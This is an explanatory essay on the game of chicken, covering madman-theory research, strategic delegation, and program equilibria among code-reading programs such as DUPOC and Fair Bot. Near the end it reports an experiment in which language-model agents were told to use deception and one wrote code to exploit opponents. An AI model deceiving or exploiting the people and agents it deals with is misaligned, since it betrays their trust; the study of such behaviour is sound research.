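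In the version of chicken where a crash is worth −26, suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A will attack if B resists. Resisting is worth 4 − (30 × 0.2) = −2 to B on average, and yielding is worth 1, so B should yield. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that A will attack after B yields, with results as bad as a crash. Yielding is then worth 1 − (27 × 0.2) = −4.4 on average, so B should resist. If yielding doesn't lower the risk of attack, B should resist at any risk below 100%. If yielding would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, it would be worth −1.7, which is slightly better than resisting.

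The problem is worse if the concession would make A stronger. McManus and Andrew Kydd modeled a state that can still attack after its demand has been met, and found that a lower cost of war can make it harder for that state to get its way peacefully, because its target is afraid to give up anything it might need for defense later. A target that expects war eventually may also prefer to fight before the mad leader grows stronger, though some will give in to gain time.

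McManus's answer is that madness helps if it is confined to one issue. She sorts perceived madness by how the leader decides and by how widely the madness applies, and illustrates each combination with a leader whose adversaries saw him that way:

| | Calculates, but from extreme preferences | Doesn't always weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On some issues or under provocation** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
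| **On everything** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein | Harmful: Muammar Gaddafi |

In 1938, Hitler's opponents thought he cared extremely strongly about uniting Germans in one state. If that had been all he wanted, giving him the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, would have satisfied him. After he occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain and France stopped believing that was his only aim and promised to defend Poland.

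Leaders who lose their temper when provoked can also make credible threats, but McManus expects them to gain less, because some opponents who would back down if war were certain will take the risk when it is only possible. She doesn't treat the four cases as proof, since other things affected how each crisis ended.

Baliga similarly argues that a successful madman has to be clever enough to act crazy when others defy him and accommodating when they obey. But an opponent who sees this self-control may conclude that the leader isn't mad and stop believing the threat.

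### Leaders' reputations and military disputes

McManus also tested the theory statistically by comparing leaders' reputations for madness with records of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She measured reputation by how often news reports described a leader with words for madness. An error in her measure of military power affected the main results in the original article, and McManus (2020) published corrected results in *Crazy Like a Fox?*.

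The first analysis asked whether a reputation for madness deters challenges. It covered 62,384 observations, each of one leader who might start a dispute and one who might be the target in a given year. The second asked whether targets resisted in the 759 disputes that did occur. Applying the corrected estimates to a case with an average risk gives the following probabilities:

| Leader's reputation for madness | Another state starts a dispute with this leader in a given year | The target responds with force or threats when this leader starts a dispute |
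|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.7% | 42% |
| **Slight** | 1.1% | 35% |
| **Strong** | 6.0% | 59% |

The 35% is not statistically distinguishable from the 42%. The other differences are statistically significant and go against the madman theory. Other states were far more likely to challenge leaders with a strong reputation for madness, and more likely to stand up to them. These leaders also didn't behave like the madmen of the theory. When someone else started the dispute, they were less likely than other leaders to respond in kind (about 22% against 42%).

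The deterrence finding is the more secure of the two. It held up in nearly all of McManus's alternative tests, although Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. Other governments may have challenged him more for his actions, such as invading Kuwait, than for his reputation for madness. McManus controlled for the disputes a leader had recently started, but that control is unlikely to capture everything that made other governments hostile.

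The finding about resistance rests on only about 14 disputes started by leaders with strong reputations for madness. It disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years, and when she looked only at disputes in which the challenger wanted to change the status quo, the ones most relevant to winning concessions. An early version of the research, described on an LSE blog in 2017, found some support for the madman theory on this point. A state can also refuse to concede without responding with force.

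McManus did find that a slight reputation for madness may help one group, the leaders of weaker countries. Targets were less likely to resist a leader with this reputation when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military power. This fits the objection about promises, because a weak country is less able to exploit a concession by attacking again.

### Survey experiments and costs at home

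Survey experiments can separate a leader's reputation for madness from the conduct that earned it, which historical records cannot do. In five such experiments, *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. Most earlier research had found less support for the bargaining advantages. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, CEIBS's summary of research that includes a survey and a survey experiment, reports that madness makes threats more credible and commitments to peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong.

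Psychologists have found that people who show anger or switch between emotions can get larger concessions in negotiations. Anger may work best when it is rare, since Seanon Wong's research on the Berlin crisis suggests that it can influence an opponent when it comes from a usually calm leader. Such anger is much closer to McManus's madness about one issue than to a general reputation for being unstable.

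A reputation for madness loses a leader support at home because voters want competent leaders. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* argues that this also weakens the leader abroad, because foreign governments doubt that an unpopular leader can keep up a costly threat. A public that won't tolerate the cost of a trade war therefore makes it harder for the leader to hold out, whereas in Putnam's two-level games, a legislature that won't approve concessions helps a negotiator hold out.

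### Trump

Most of the recent debate is about Donald Trump. In 2017, during trade talks with South Korea, he reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to tell the Koreans "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" instead of giving them a 30-day deadline. Trump's economic adviser, Gary Cohn, reportedly took the letter of withdrawal off Trump's desk. In 2019, Trump claimed that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. Latham (2026) writes that the White House now seems to regard erratic behavior as a strategic asset.

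The evidence from Trump's 2025 tariffs is mixed. After he announced them, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower barriers to American goods, and Britain made limited concessions in a trade deal. But after the public and businesses reacted badly, he paused the tariffs for 90 days without having reached a single deal. He then cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% without getting specific, substantive concessions in return.

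Seitz and Talmadge attribute the British concessions to the size of the American economy. They think Trump has a reputation for being reckless but sensitive to costs, and mention the Wall Street acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". They also apply to him three problems from their 2020 study, *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*: leaders struggle to convince others that they are mad, to make clear what they want, and to reassure those who give in. For example, Trump has complained to Canada about its defense spending, fentanyl smuggling and trade practices, so it can't be sure which concession would satisfy him. Canada renegotiated a trade agreement at his request in his first term, and he has since reopened the issue.

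The historian James Boys takes the strategy more seriously. He argues in a new book that calculated irrationality can frighten adversaries into submission, though at enormous risk. He discussed the book at an event announced in the Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026). The trade concessions fit both his view and Seitz and Talmadge's, because nobody knows what a calmer president with the same economy behind him would have won.

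Trump's conflict with Iran has revived the question of whether he is only acting mad. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) suggests that he may be doing openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. Iran's leaders can notice an open threat more easily than Nixon's alert, but they can also read that the madness may be an act. The Washington Examiner also reports that more fighting has followed Trump's claims that peace was near. If Iran's leaders expect the fighting to continue whatever they agree to, they have little reason to concede, whether or not they think he is mad.

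## Does it help to send an aggressive agent in one's place?

A leader can get the advantages of madness without being mad or acting mad by sending someone who really would rather crash than yield. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal, whose interests are at stake, appoints an agent with different incentives and lets the other side see this before play begins. Unlike a negotiator with a narrow mandate, an aggressive agent has the authority to concede but doesn't want to.

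Suppose A hires a driver who values a crash at 2 instead of 0 but otherwise shares A's preferences. Like Ellsberg's player with unusual payoffs, this driver goes straight whatever B does. If B drives in person and knows whom A hired, B swerves, so A gets 4 and B gets 1.

B can hire the same kind of driver. If A and B both do, the drivers crash. Each driver values the crash at 2, but A and B still get 0.

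Now suppose A and B decide at the same time whether to drive or hire, and each sees the other's decision before the race. If both drive, they play ordinary chicken, which gives each an average of 2 in the mixed equilibrium. The choice of driver then has these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B drives | B hires an aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A hires an aggressive driver** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

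Choosing whether to hire an aggressive driver is another game of chicken, in which hiring is equivalent to going straight. Each player wants to be the only one who hires, but would rather drive if the other hires. In the mixed equilibrium, each hires with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 4/3. The chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%, so both would be better off if no aggressive drivers were available. A can still get 4 by hiring first and showing B the contract, so the players now race to hire rather than to commit.

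### Managers rewarded for sales

The founding models are about firms. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), and Steven Sklivas (1987) studied why an owner who wants only profit might reward a manager for sales as well as profit. In the basic case, two firms simultaneously choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition.

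Suppose each unit costs $40 to make, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce in total. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60, and each firm earns $400.

A's owner then adds a sales bonus that makes A's manager value each sale at $15 more than it brings in. The owner can cut the manager's fixed salary so that total pay doesn't rise. A's manager now wants to produce more. B's manager knows this and produces less, because A's extra output will lower the price. A makes 30 units and B makes 15, so A earns $450 and B earns $225.

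B's owner can do the same. When both owners pay a bonus of $12 per sale, neither can gain by changing it. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price falls to $52, and each firm earns $288.

| | B's owner pays no bonus | B's owner pays a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner pays no bonus** | $400, $400 | $225, $450 |
| **A's owner pays a bonus** | $450, $225 | $288, $288 |

The owners' choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by paying a bonus whatever the other does. Two aggressive managers reduce each other's profits, but each firm still earns $288, more than the $225 it would earn if only its rival had an aggressive manager. Two aggressive drivers do far more damage, so in chicken the best reply to an aggressive driver is not to send one of your own.

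*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) notes that with more firms, too, all those competing in this way would be better off if nobody used delegates. In *A note on strategic delegation*, Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn (2007) studied managers rewarded for market share instead of sales. Profits were higher than with sales bonuses but still lower than without delegates, and each owner still did best to offer the market-share contract. The firms' lost profits benefit their customers, who pay less.

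### When an aggressive agent backfires

An aggressive agent helps if the other side's best reply to aggression is to give way. If the best reply is to fight back, a gentle agent is better.

An aggressive agent can hurt the firm that appoints it when firms compete by setting prices. Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. The number of units each sells is 42 minus its own price in dollars plus half the other's price. If both managers maximize profit, each shop charges $28 and earns $784. If A appoints a manager who will visibly charge $26, B cuts its price to $27.50 and A earns only $773.50. If A's manager will visibly charge $30, B raises its price to $28.50 and A earns $787.50. B gains more than A, earning about $812.

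Potters and Yang tested this in the laboratory in *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (2019). Principals did not give their agents cooperative incentives in the kind of game where, in theory, they should. The agents were more cooperative than theory predicts anyway, so the principals may not have needed to encourage them.

In contests such as lawsuits and lobbying campaigns, by contrast, the better strategy depends on which side is stronger. Kyung Hwan Baik and In-Gyu Kim (1997) introduced delegation to the theory of contests with a model in which each side could hire a delegate, either for the delegate's greater skill or as a commitment.

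Suppose winning is worth $180 to A and $90 to B, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Without commitments, A spends $40 and B spends $20. A wins two times in three and gains an average of $80 after subtracting its spending, while B gains an average of $10.

- If A sends an agent who will certainly spend $90, B cannot gain by spending anything. A wins and is left with $90.
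- If B sends an agent who will spend only $11.25, A's best reply is to spend $33.75. B's average gain rises to $11.25 and A's to $101.25.

The favorite gains from sending an aggressive agent, and the underdog from sending a mild one. If the prize is worth the same to both sides, neither kind of agent helps. Mild agents also make contests less wasteful. *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* (Brandauer and Englmaier, 2006) found that delegation can reduce the resources groups spend fighting each other.

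### Secret and renegotiable contracts

The main objection is that the other side often can't see the agent's real contract. Katz (1991) asked in *Game-Playing Agents* whether a contract can commit a principal if nobody else can observe it.

In the example of the two firms, suppose A's owner announces the $15 bonus, and B's manager believes it and makes 15 units. A would then earn the most by making 22.5 units instead of 30, which would raise its profit from $450 to about $506, so the owner has a reason to drop the bonus in secret. If B's manager foresees this, he will ignore the announcement, and both firms will make 20 units, as they would without bonuses.

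A secret contract doesn't help in chicken either. A wants the hired driver to go straight if B swerves, but to swerve if B goes straight, and can secretly instruct the driver to do so. So the game has the same equilibria as it would without the driver, including the one in which A's side yields.

Katz proved that secret contracts cannot commit a principal if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. He thought these conditions would usually fail, and that a contract written to solve those problems could then also commit the principal. For example, a firm might pay its manager by sales because it can't see how hard he works. A rival that knows this can expect him to sell aggressively without seeing the contract.

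This reply holds for some secret contracts, but not for one whose only purpose is to intimidate the other side. Later work on contests also suggests that secrecy weakens the strategic part of an agent's pay. In *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, Baik and Kim (2014) compared visible and hidden contracts that pay each side's delegate according to the result, and found that the gap between the delegates' pay was narrower when the contracts were hidden.

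A principal may also have the power to commit but no way to prove it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) models a principal who offers a contract but may be tempted to break it once the other party has acted. Some principals are less tempted than others, but none can prove this or write it into the contract. The paper concludes that commitment power hidden in this way has no effect.

Even a visible contract may not be binding if the principal can rewrite it. Suppose A's driver is on the road and B has thrown away his steering wheel. A now wants the driver to swerve, which would raise A's payoff from 0 to 1 but lower the driver's from 2 to 1. If payoffs are in money, A can only just afford to compensate the driver. A driver who valued a crash at 1.5 would need only 0.5 in compensation, so B would have less reason to fear him.

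The problem is worse when a crash would be catastrophic. If a crash were worth −26 to A, A would gain 27 by having the driver swerve and could buy off a far more aggressive driver. The principal needs an agent whom A can't reach or who is too expensive to persuade, just as the house buyer with the bet needs a third party whom the seller can't pay off.

Public contracts that nobody can change can do more than make an agent aggressive. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai (1991) studied games that people play only once, through delegates. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, work of this kind yields partial "folk theorems", which show that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A delegate whose fixed instructions depend on the other delegate's instructions is much like a program that reads another program.

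### Experiments with delegates

People in experiments don't always use delegates as the theory predicts. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, used the ultimatum game, where the responder can only accept or reject the proposer's offer. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. The delegate could not serve as a commitment device for the proposer, so the larger share must have had another cause. Responders may have been less willing to reject a low offer because the rejection would also hurt the delegate.

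Responders did worse when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see, although in theory a hidden contract should have had no effect. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers thought such a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Using a delegate therefore encouraged tough offers, which a useful commitment would have deterred.

A responder with a visible contract is in a stronger position, because the contract can reward the delegate for refusing low offers. But responders who could use delegates this way did not use the advantage as fully as they could have, much like the responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment.

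Firm owners in experiments were cautious too. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners chose between paying their managers for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. They rarely chose the bonus, though theory predicted they would. Their choice was sensible because an aggressive manager helps only if the rival manager produces less, and when only one manager had a bonus, the managers did not choose the quantities the theory predicted.

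*Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly* (Du, Ye and Heywood, 2013) studied a private firm competing with a public one. When robots played the managers, the owners gave sales about as much weight in the managers' contracts as theory predicts. A robot manager follows its incentives exactly, so an owner can predict what a contract will do. Human managers may also care about fairness or revenge, and a contract doesn't remove those motives.

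### The evolution of visible preferences

An owner who hires an aggressive manager chooses someone else's preferences. Evolution can produce a similar result without anyone choosing it, if preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. *Indirect Evolution versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) compares the two processes as explanations of economic institutions.

Economists have often used evolution to argue the opposite. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman held that competition would drive out firms that failed to maximize profit, even if no firm set out to maximize it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel disputed this in *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proving that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from the player's actual payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player. As long as evolution favors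 preferences that earn higher payoffs, it will not eliminate such distortions.

A small distortion does little direct harm, because a player whose choice is already close to the best one loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. But if others can see the distortion, their reactions can have a much larger effect. In the example of the two firms, suppose A's manager values each sale at $1 more than it brings in. If B doesn't react, A produces half a unit too much and loses 25 cents. If B knows about the manager's preferences and cuts its output, A's profit rises from $400 to about $406.

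The same process can spread aggressive drivers through a population. Suppose some drivers really value a crash at 2, though a crash still gives them an actual payoff of 0, and everyone can see who they are. An aggressive driver gets 4 against an ordinary driver and 0 against another aggressive one. Two ordinary drivers average 2 each. These are the payoffs in the table for hiring a driver, so aggressive drivers spread until they make up two-thirds of the population. Both types then average only 4/3.

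The result is different if preferences are hidden, because ordinary drivers can then respond only to how often drivers in general go straight. As long as aggressive drivers make up no more than half of the population, ordinary drivers swerve often enough that half of all drivers go straight. Everyone then averages a payoff of 2, so aggressive drivers have no advantage. If aggressive drivers become more than half of the population, they do worse than ordinary drivers.

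Real preferences are usually partly observable, since people can often recognize a stubborn or hot-tempered opponent but sometimes get it wrong. Heifetz and colleagues show that players who maximize their actual payoffs don't necessarily prevail in this case either.

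## Which programs avoid yielding when each reads the other's code?

An aggressive delegate goes straight against every opponent, but a program that reads the other player's code can go straight against some opponents and swerve against others. Its designer can therefore give the other player a reason to submit suitable code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes this as a form of conditional delegation. Legal contracts work similarly, since each party commits to honoring the contract if the other does too.

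Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. In chicken, many pairs meet this condition, with very different results for the players.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that describes which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it as two conditions. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player must get at least their punishment level.

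In chicken, that level is 1, the payoff for yielding. The theorem therefore allows any payoffs that the players can produce in this way, as long as neither gets less than 1. Here are some examples:

| What the programs do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| A's tosses a fair coin, B's swerves | 3.5 | 2 | 0% |
| A's goes straight, B's swerves | 4 | 1 | 0% |
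| Both toss a fair coin | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Each goes straight with probability 78% | 1 | 1 | 61% |

The players can sustain any row by both submitting the same text, which contains one instruction for A and one for B. Each program compares the other's text with its own. If the texts match, it follows the instruction for its player, and otherwise it goes straight. A player who submits anything else therefore faces an opponent who goes straight, and gets at most 1.

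Readable code can thus make the draw stable, which it isn't in the ordinary game. But it can also keep both players at a 61% chance of crashing.

### Copy-checkers

The simplest program for the first row is "swerve if your code equals mine, otherwise go straight". If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1.

A copy-checker goes straight against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that does the same thing. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to the code is enough to cause a mismatch. Two copy-checkers written in different programming languages also fail to match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mismatch would give each player a payoff of 1, but in chicken both go straight and crash.

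### A responder against a constant program

Suppose A submits "always go straight" and B submits a responder, which runs A's program and then does the opposite. A gets 4 and B gets 1. This is also an equilibrium, because A already has the highest payoff in the table and no program can get B more than 1 against one that always goes straight.

If A expected a copy-checker instead of a responder, A's best choice would be the same copy-checker, and both would get 3.

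### Why two responders never settle

If both players submit responders, the programs run each other forever, and more computing time wouldn't help. Two identical programs that don't use chance must produce the same action, but each responder has to do the opposite of the other, which is impossible. If the responders have different code, either A or B could yield, and the rule doesn't determine which.

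The result then depends on how the game treats a program that never finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows for a default action in that case, such as defection. The equivalent in chicken is going straight, so with that default two responders would crash.

A designer can make the responder finish by adding a small probability, ε, that it swerves without simulating its opponent. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that does this. The program simulating it goes straight, the one before that swerves, and the choices alternate back to the start.

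If q is the probability that such a program swerves against its copy, then q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q), so q = 1/(2 − ε), which is just above one half when ε is small. Because the two programs' chains have independent random lengths, the result is almost the same as the mixed equilibrium. Each player gets about 2 on average, and they crash nearly one time in four. Either player could still get 4 by switching to "always go straight".

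### Responders that use proofs

A program can also try to prove what the other will do, rather than run it. If it searches only for proofs up to some maximum length, it always finishes.

Suppose the program "go straight if I can prove you swerve, otherwise swerve" faces its own copy. If it found a proof that the copy swerves, it would go straight, and so would the copy, since it is the same program. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which is impossible if the proof system proves only true statements. So neither program finds a proof, both swerve, and each player gets 3.

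However, this pair is not an equilibrium. Suppose A switches to a program that always goes straight. Because A's new program never swerves, B's program cannot prove that it does. B's program therefore swerves, and A's payoff rises from 3 to 4.

The default action matters. Two copies of the program "swerve if I can prove you go straight, otherwise go straight" crash, although the program seems to follow the same rule and, with a long enough search, does the same thing against constant programs. A proof that the copy goes straight would make both swerve, so no such proof exists, and both go straight by default.

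Duclaux and colleagues use a program of this self-defeating kind to show that proving a search will fail can be harder than running it. The first responder swerves against its copy, but no proof within its search limit can show this, because the program would find any such proof and go straight.

A version with a vastly larger search limit could check every proof that the smaller version considers, find that none of them works, and go straight. If the limits differ enough, the player with the smaller one yields.

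### Programs that swerve only with proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Their code doesn't refer to payoffs, so the programs behave the same way in chicken, with swerving in place of cooperating and going straight in place of defecting.

In chicken, DUPOC (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") swerves if it can prove that the other program will swerve, and otherwise goes straight. It never yields, because it swerves only when the other program will swerve too.

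When two DUPOCs play each other with a large enough search limit, both find a proof and swerve, even though they would seem to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. When Critch and his co-authors asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here it works as follows:

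1. Let P be the statement that DUPOC swerves against its copy.
2. DUPOC's code makes it swerve if it finds a proof of P, so the system can prove that P is true if P is provable.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both programs find the proof and swerve.

Critch extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, which an actual program needs. The theorem doesn't help the proof-based responder, because a proof that its copy swerves would make it go straight.

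Two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium in chicken. Each player gets 3, and neither can get 4 by switching programs, because DUPOC never swerves against a program that goes straight. Unlike a copy-checker, DUPOC can swerve against programs with different code if it can prove they swerve.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could cooperate in the same way. Suppose two institutions have inspected each other's rules, and each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. They could sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate, and this prediction would be self-fulfilling even though the statement is not a contract.

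CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks more peaceful but does much worse. In chicken, it goes straight if it can prove that its opponent will go straight, and otherwise it swerves. By Löb's theorem, two CUPODs prove that they will both go straight, so they crash. If their searches were too short to find the proof, they would both swerve.

Critch and colleagues warn that institutions could have this problem too. Two institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could end up in conflict once they become transparent. They recommend that institutions about to reveal their workings first consider adopting policies like DUPOC's.

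### The machine-checked results

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would go straight against CUPOD and CUPOD would swerve, but they could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a specific proof system and checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

Their proof relies on a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping the names of the two actions throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. DUPOC never swerves against a program that goes straight, so DUPOC goes straight and CUPOD swerves. In chicken, this gives DUPOC's player 4 and CUPOD's player 1.

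They also corrected a result about DIMCID, a program that goes straight if it can prove that "if I swerve, you go straight". Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But if the other program always swerves, the quoted statement is true only if DIMCID goes straight. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID go straight and so make it true. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds such a proof, so it goes straight and gets 4 in chicken.

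The outcomes of some match-ups are still unknown. One program cooperates with every program except CUPOD, so in chicken it would swerve against DUPOC. Whether DUPOC can prove this within its search limit depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If it can, both programs swerve and get 3. If not, DUPOC goes straight and gets 4, while the other program gets 1.

### Programs that run each other and cooperate

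Proofs about the other program may be impractical when it is a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the "ε-grounded Fair Bot", which only has to run the other program. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the resulting action. He compared it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

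When two Fair Bots play chicken, the chain of simulations ends with a program that swerves without simulating its opponent. Every earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players always swerve.

The probability ε must not be too high. Suppose A switches to a program that goes straight with a small probability x. A gains 1 each time it goes straight while B swerves, getting 4 instead of 3. But B's Fair Bot copies A with probability 1 − ε, and A loses 2 whenever B goes straight while A swerves. Ignoring the rare crashes, A gains x and loses 2(1 − ε)x on average, so switching doesn't benefit A if ε is one half or less. In Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, the limit is two-thirds.

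Oesterheld later showed that players can use different programs of this sort and still cooperate. His 2022 note covers the Fair Bot, DUPOC and two other programs:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's.
- PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects.

With suitable settings, any two of these four programs cooperate, so in chicken both would swerve. None of them cooperates reliably with a copy-checker.

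In chicken, PrudentBot's second test instead detects programs that yield to "always go straight". PrudentBot goes straight against the proof-based responder, which then swerves, so PrudentBot's player gets 4.

Fair Bots are harder to use with more than two players. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, a program that simulates two others starts a growing number of simulations that may never end. The paper's programs avoid this, but they can sustain every outcome covered by the folk theorem only if they share a source of randomness.

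### The match-ups in chicken

The table gives the payoffs for each program, with its own player's first. It assumes long proof searches and a small ε.

| Program | Against its copy | Against "always go straight" | Against "always swerve" | Are two copies an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always go straight** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | No |
| **Always swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | No |
| **Responder that runs the other program** | Never finishes | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | No |
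| **Go straight if I can prove you swerve, otherwise swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | No |
| **Copy-checker** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | Yes |
| **DUPOC or CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | Yes |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | Yes |
| **Fair Bot** | 3, 3 | Almost 0, 0 | 3, 3 | Yes |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | No |
| **DIMCID** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | No |

If two copies of a program form an equilibrium, that program always or almost always crashes into "always go straight". Some risk of a crash is unavoidable, because if the program always yielded to "always go straight", a player facing it could switch to "always go straight" and get 4 instead of 3.

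### The cost of punishing a stubborn program

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUPOC loses nothing by defecting against a program that always defects, because defecting is the best reply. In chicken, a program that punishes a stubborn opponent by going straight gets 0 each time, instead of the 1 it would get by yielding.

If everybody submits DUPOC, nobody suffers this loss. But some players may submit "always go straight" by mistake, or because they expect to meet responders. Suppose one opponent in ten does this and the rest submit DUPOC. Another DUPOC then averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Its designer could raise the average to 2.8 by adding an exception, "swerve if the other program always goes straight".

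Each designer therefore has a reason to add the exception and leave the punishing to others. If more than three-quarters of opponents have the exception, "always go straight" earns an average payoff above 3, and players do better by switching to it.

PrudentBot discourages such exceptions because it goes straight against any program that yields to "always go straight". But the amended DUPOC can't prove that PrudentBot swerves, so it goes straight too, and they crash. PrudentBot's player loses the 3 they would have got if both programs had swerved, so they lose more by punishing a program that fails to punish than by punishing the stubborn program itself.

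A program can lose less by punishing only some of the time. If it goes straight against a stubborn program slightly more than a quarter of the time, the stubborn program's player averages just under 3 and gains nothing by being stubborn. The punisher averages almost 0.75 instead of 0. The same 25% risk deters B in Schelling's threats that leave something to chance.

### Programs that language models wrote

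Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read each other's code, though not to play chicken. In each experiment, two agents, both running on the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play a ten-round game. After each game, the agents saw the results and each other's code, then wrote new programs, until each had written ten.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting colored coins. Players earn a point for taking a coin of their own color and lose two points when the other player takes one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

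All three types of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents, but the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outperform them. GPT-4o, another language model, classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first round as showing no response to the opponent's previous program.

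The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules like tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past actions. The agents still adapted to their opponents, but mostly by rewriting their programs between games.

In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, payoff-maximizing agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix of agents.

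These results are weak evidence about a single game of chicken. A program would have no past rounds to learn from, only the other's code, and any punishment it inflicted would hurt it too. One program does resemble a player who takes advantage of a responder. In the Coin Game, a deceptive agent wrote code that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. In chicken, a program like this would go straight against a responder.

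### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) shows that some games have no equilibrium for proof-based programs that cannot use chance. In matching pennies, however one player chooses such a program, the other has a reply that wins almost every time.

Chicken has many program equilibria, and the folk theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Each player prefers an equilibrium in which the other yields. If both submit "always go straight", each hoping the other has submitted a program that yields in response, they crash.

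Even players who both want the draw can crash, for example if A submits a copy-checker and B submits DUPOC. Each program can read the other perfectly, but A and B can't change their code after submitting it. Designers can prepare for this with renegotiation programs, which replace a bad default outcome with a better one if both programs specify the same replacement.

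## What happens when both players commit?

If both drivers throw their steering wheels out of the window, neither can swerve and they crash. Both may know this and still hurry to commit, because a driver who commits in time gets 4 and one who is too late gets 1.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described how this can trap agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who will probably give in without retaliating, and they give in to threats they believe. In chicken, A is a bully for going straight because B will swerve, and B is a coward for swerving.

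To be first, an agent has to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, so each wants to commit while it still knows little. But with more time to learn and think, an agent might have seen that its commitment was dangerous.

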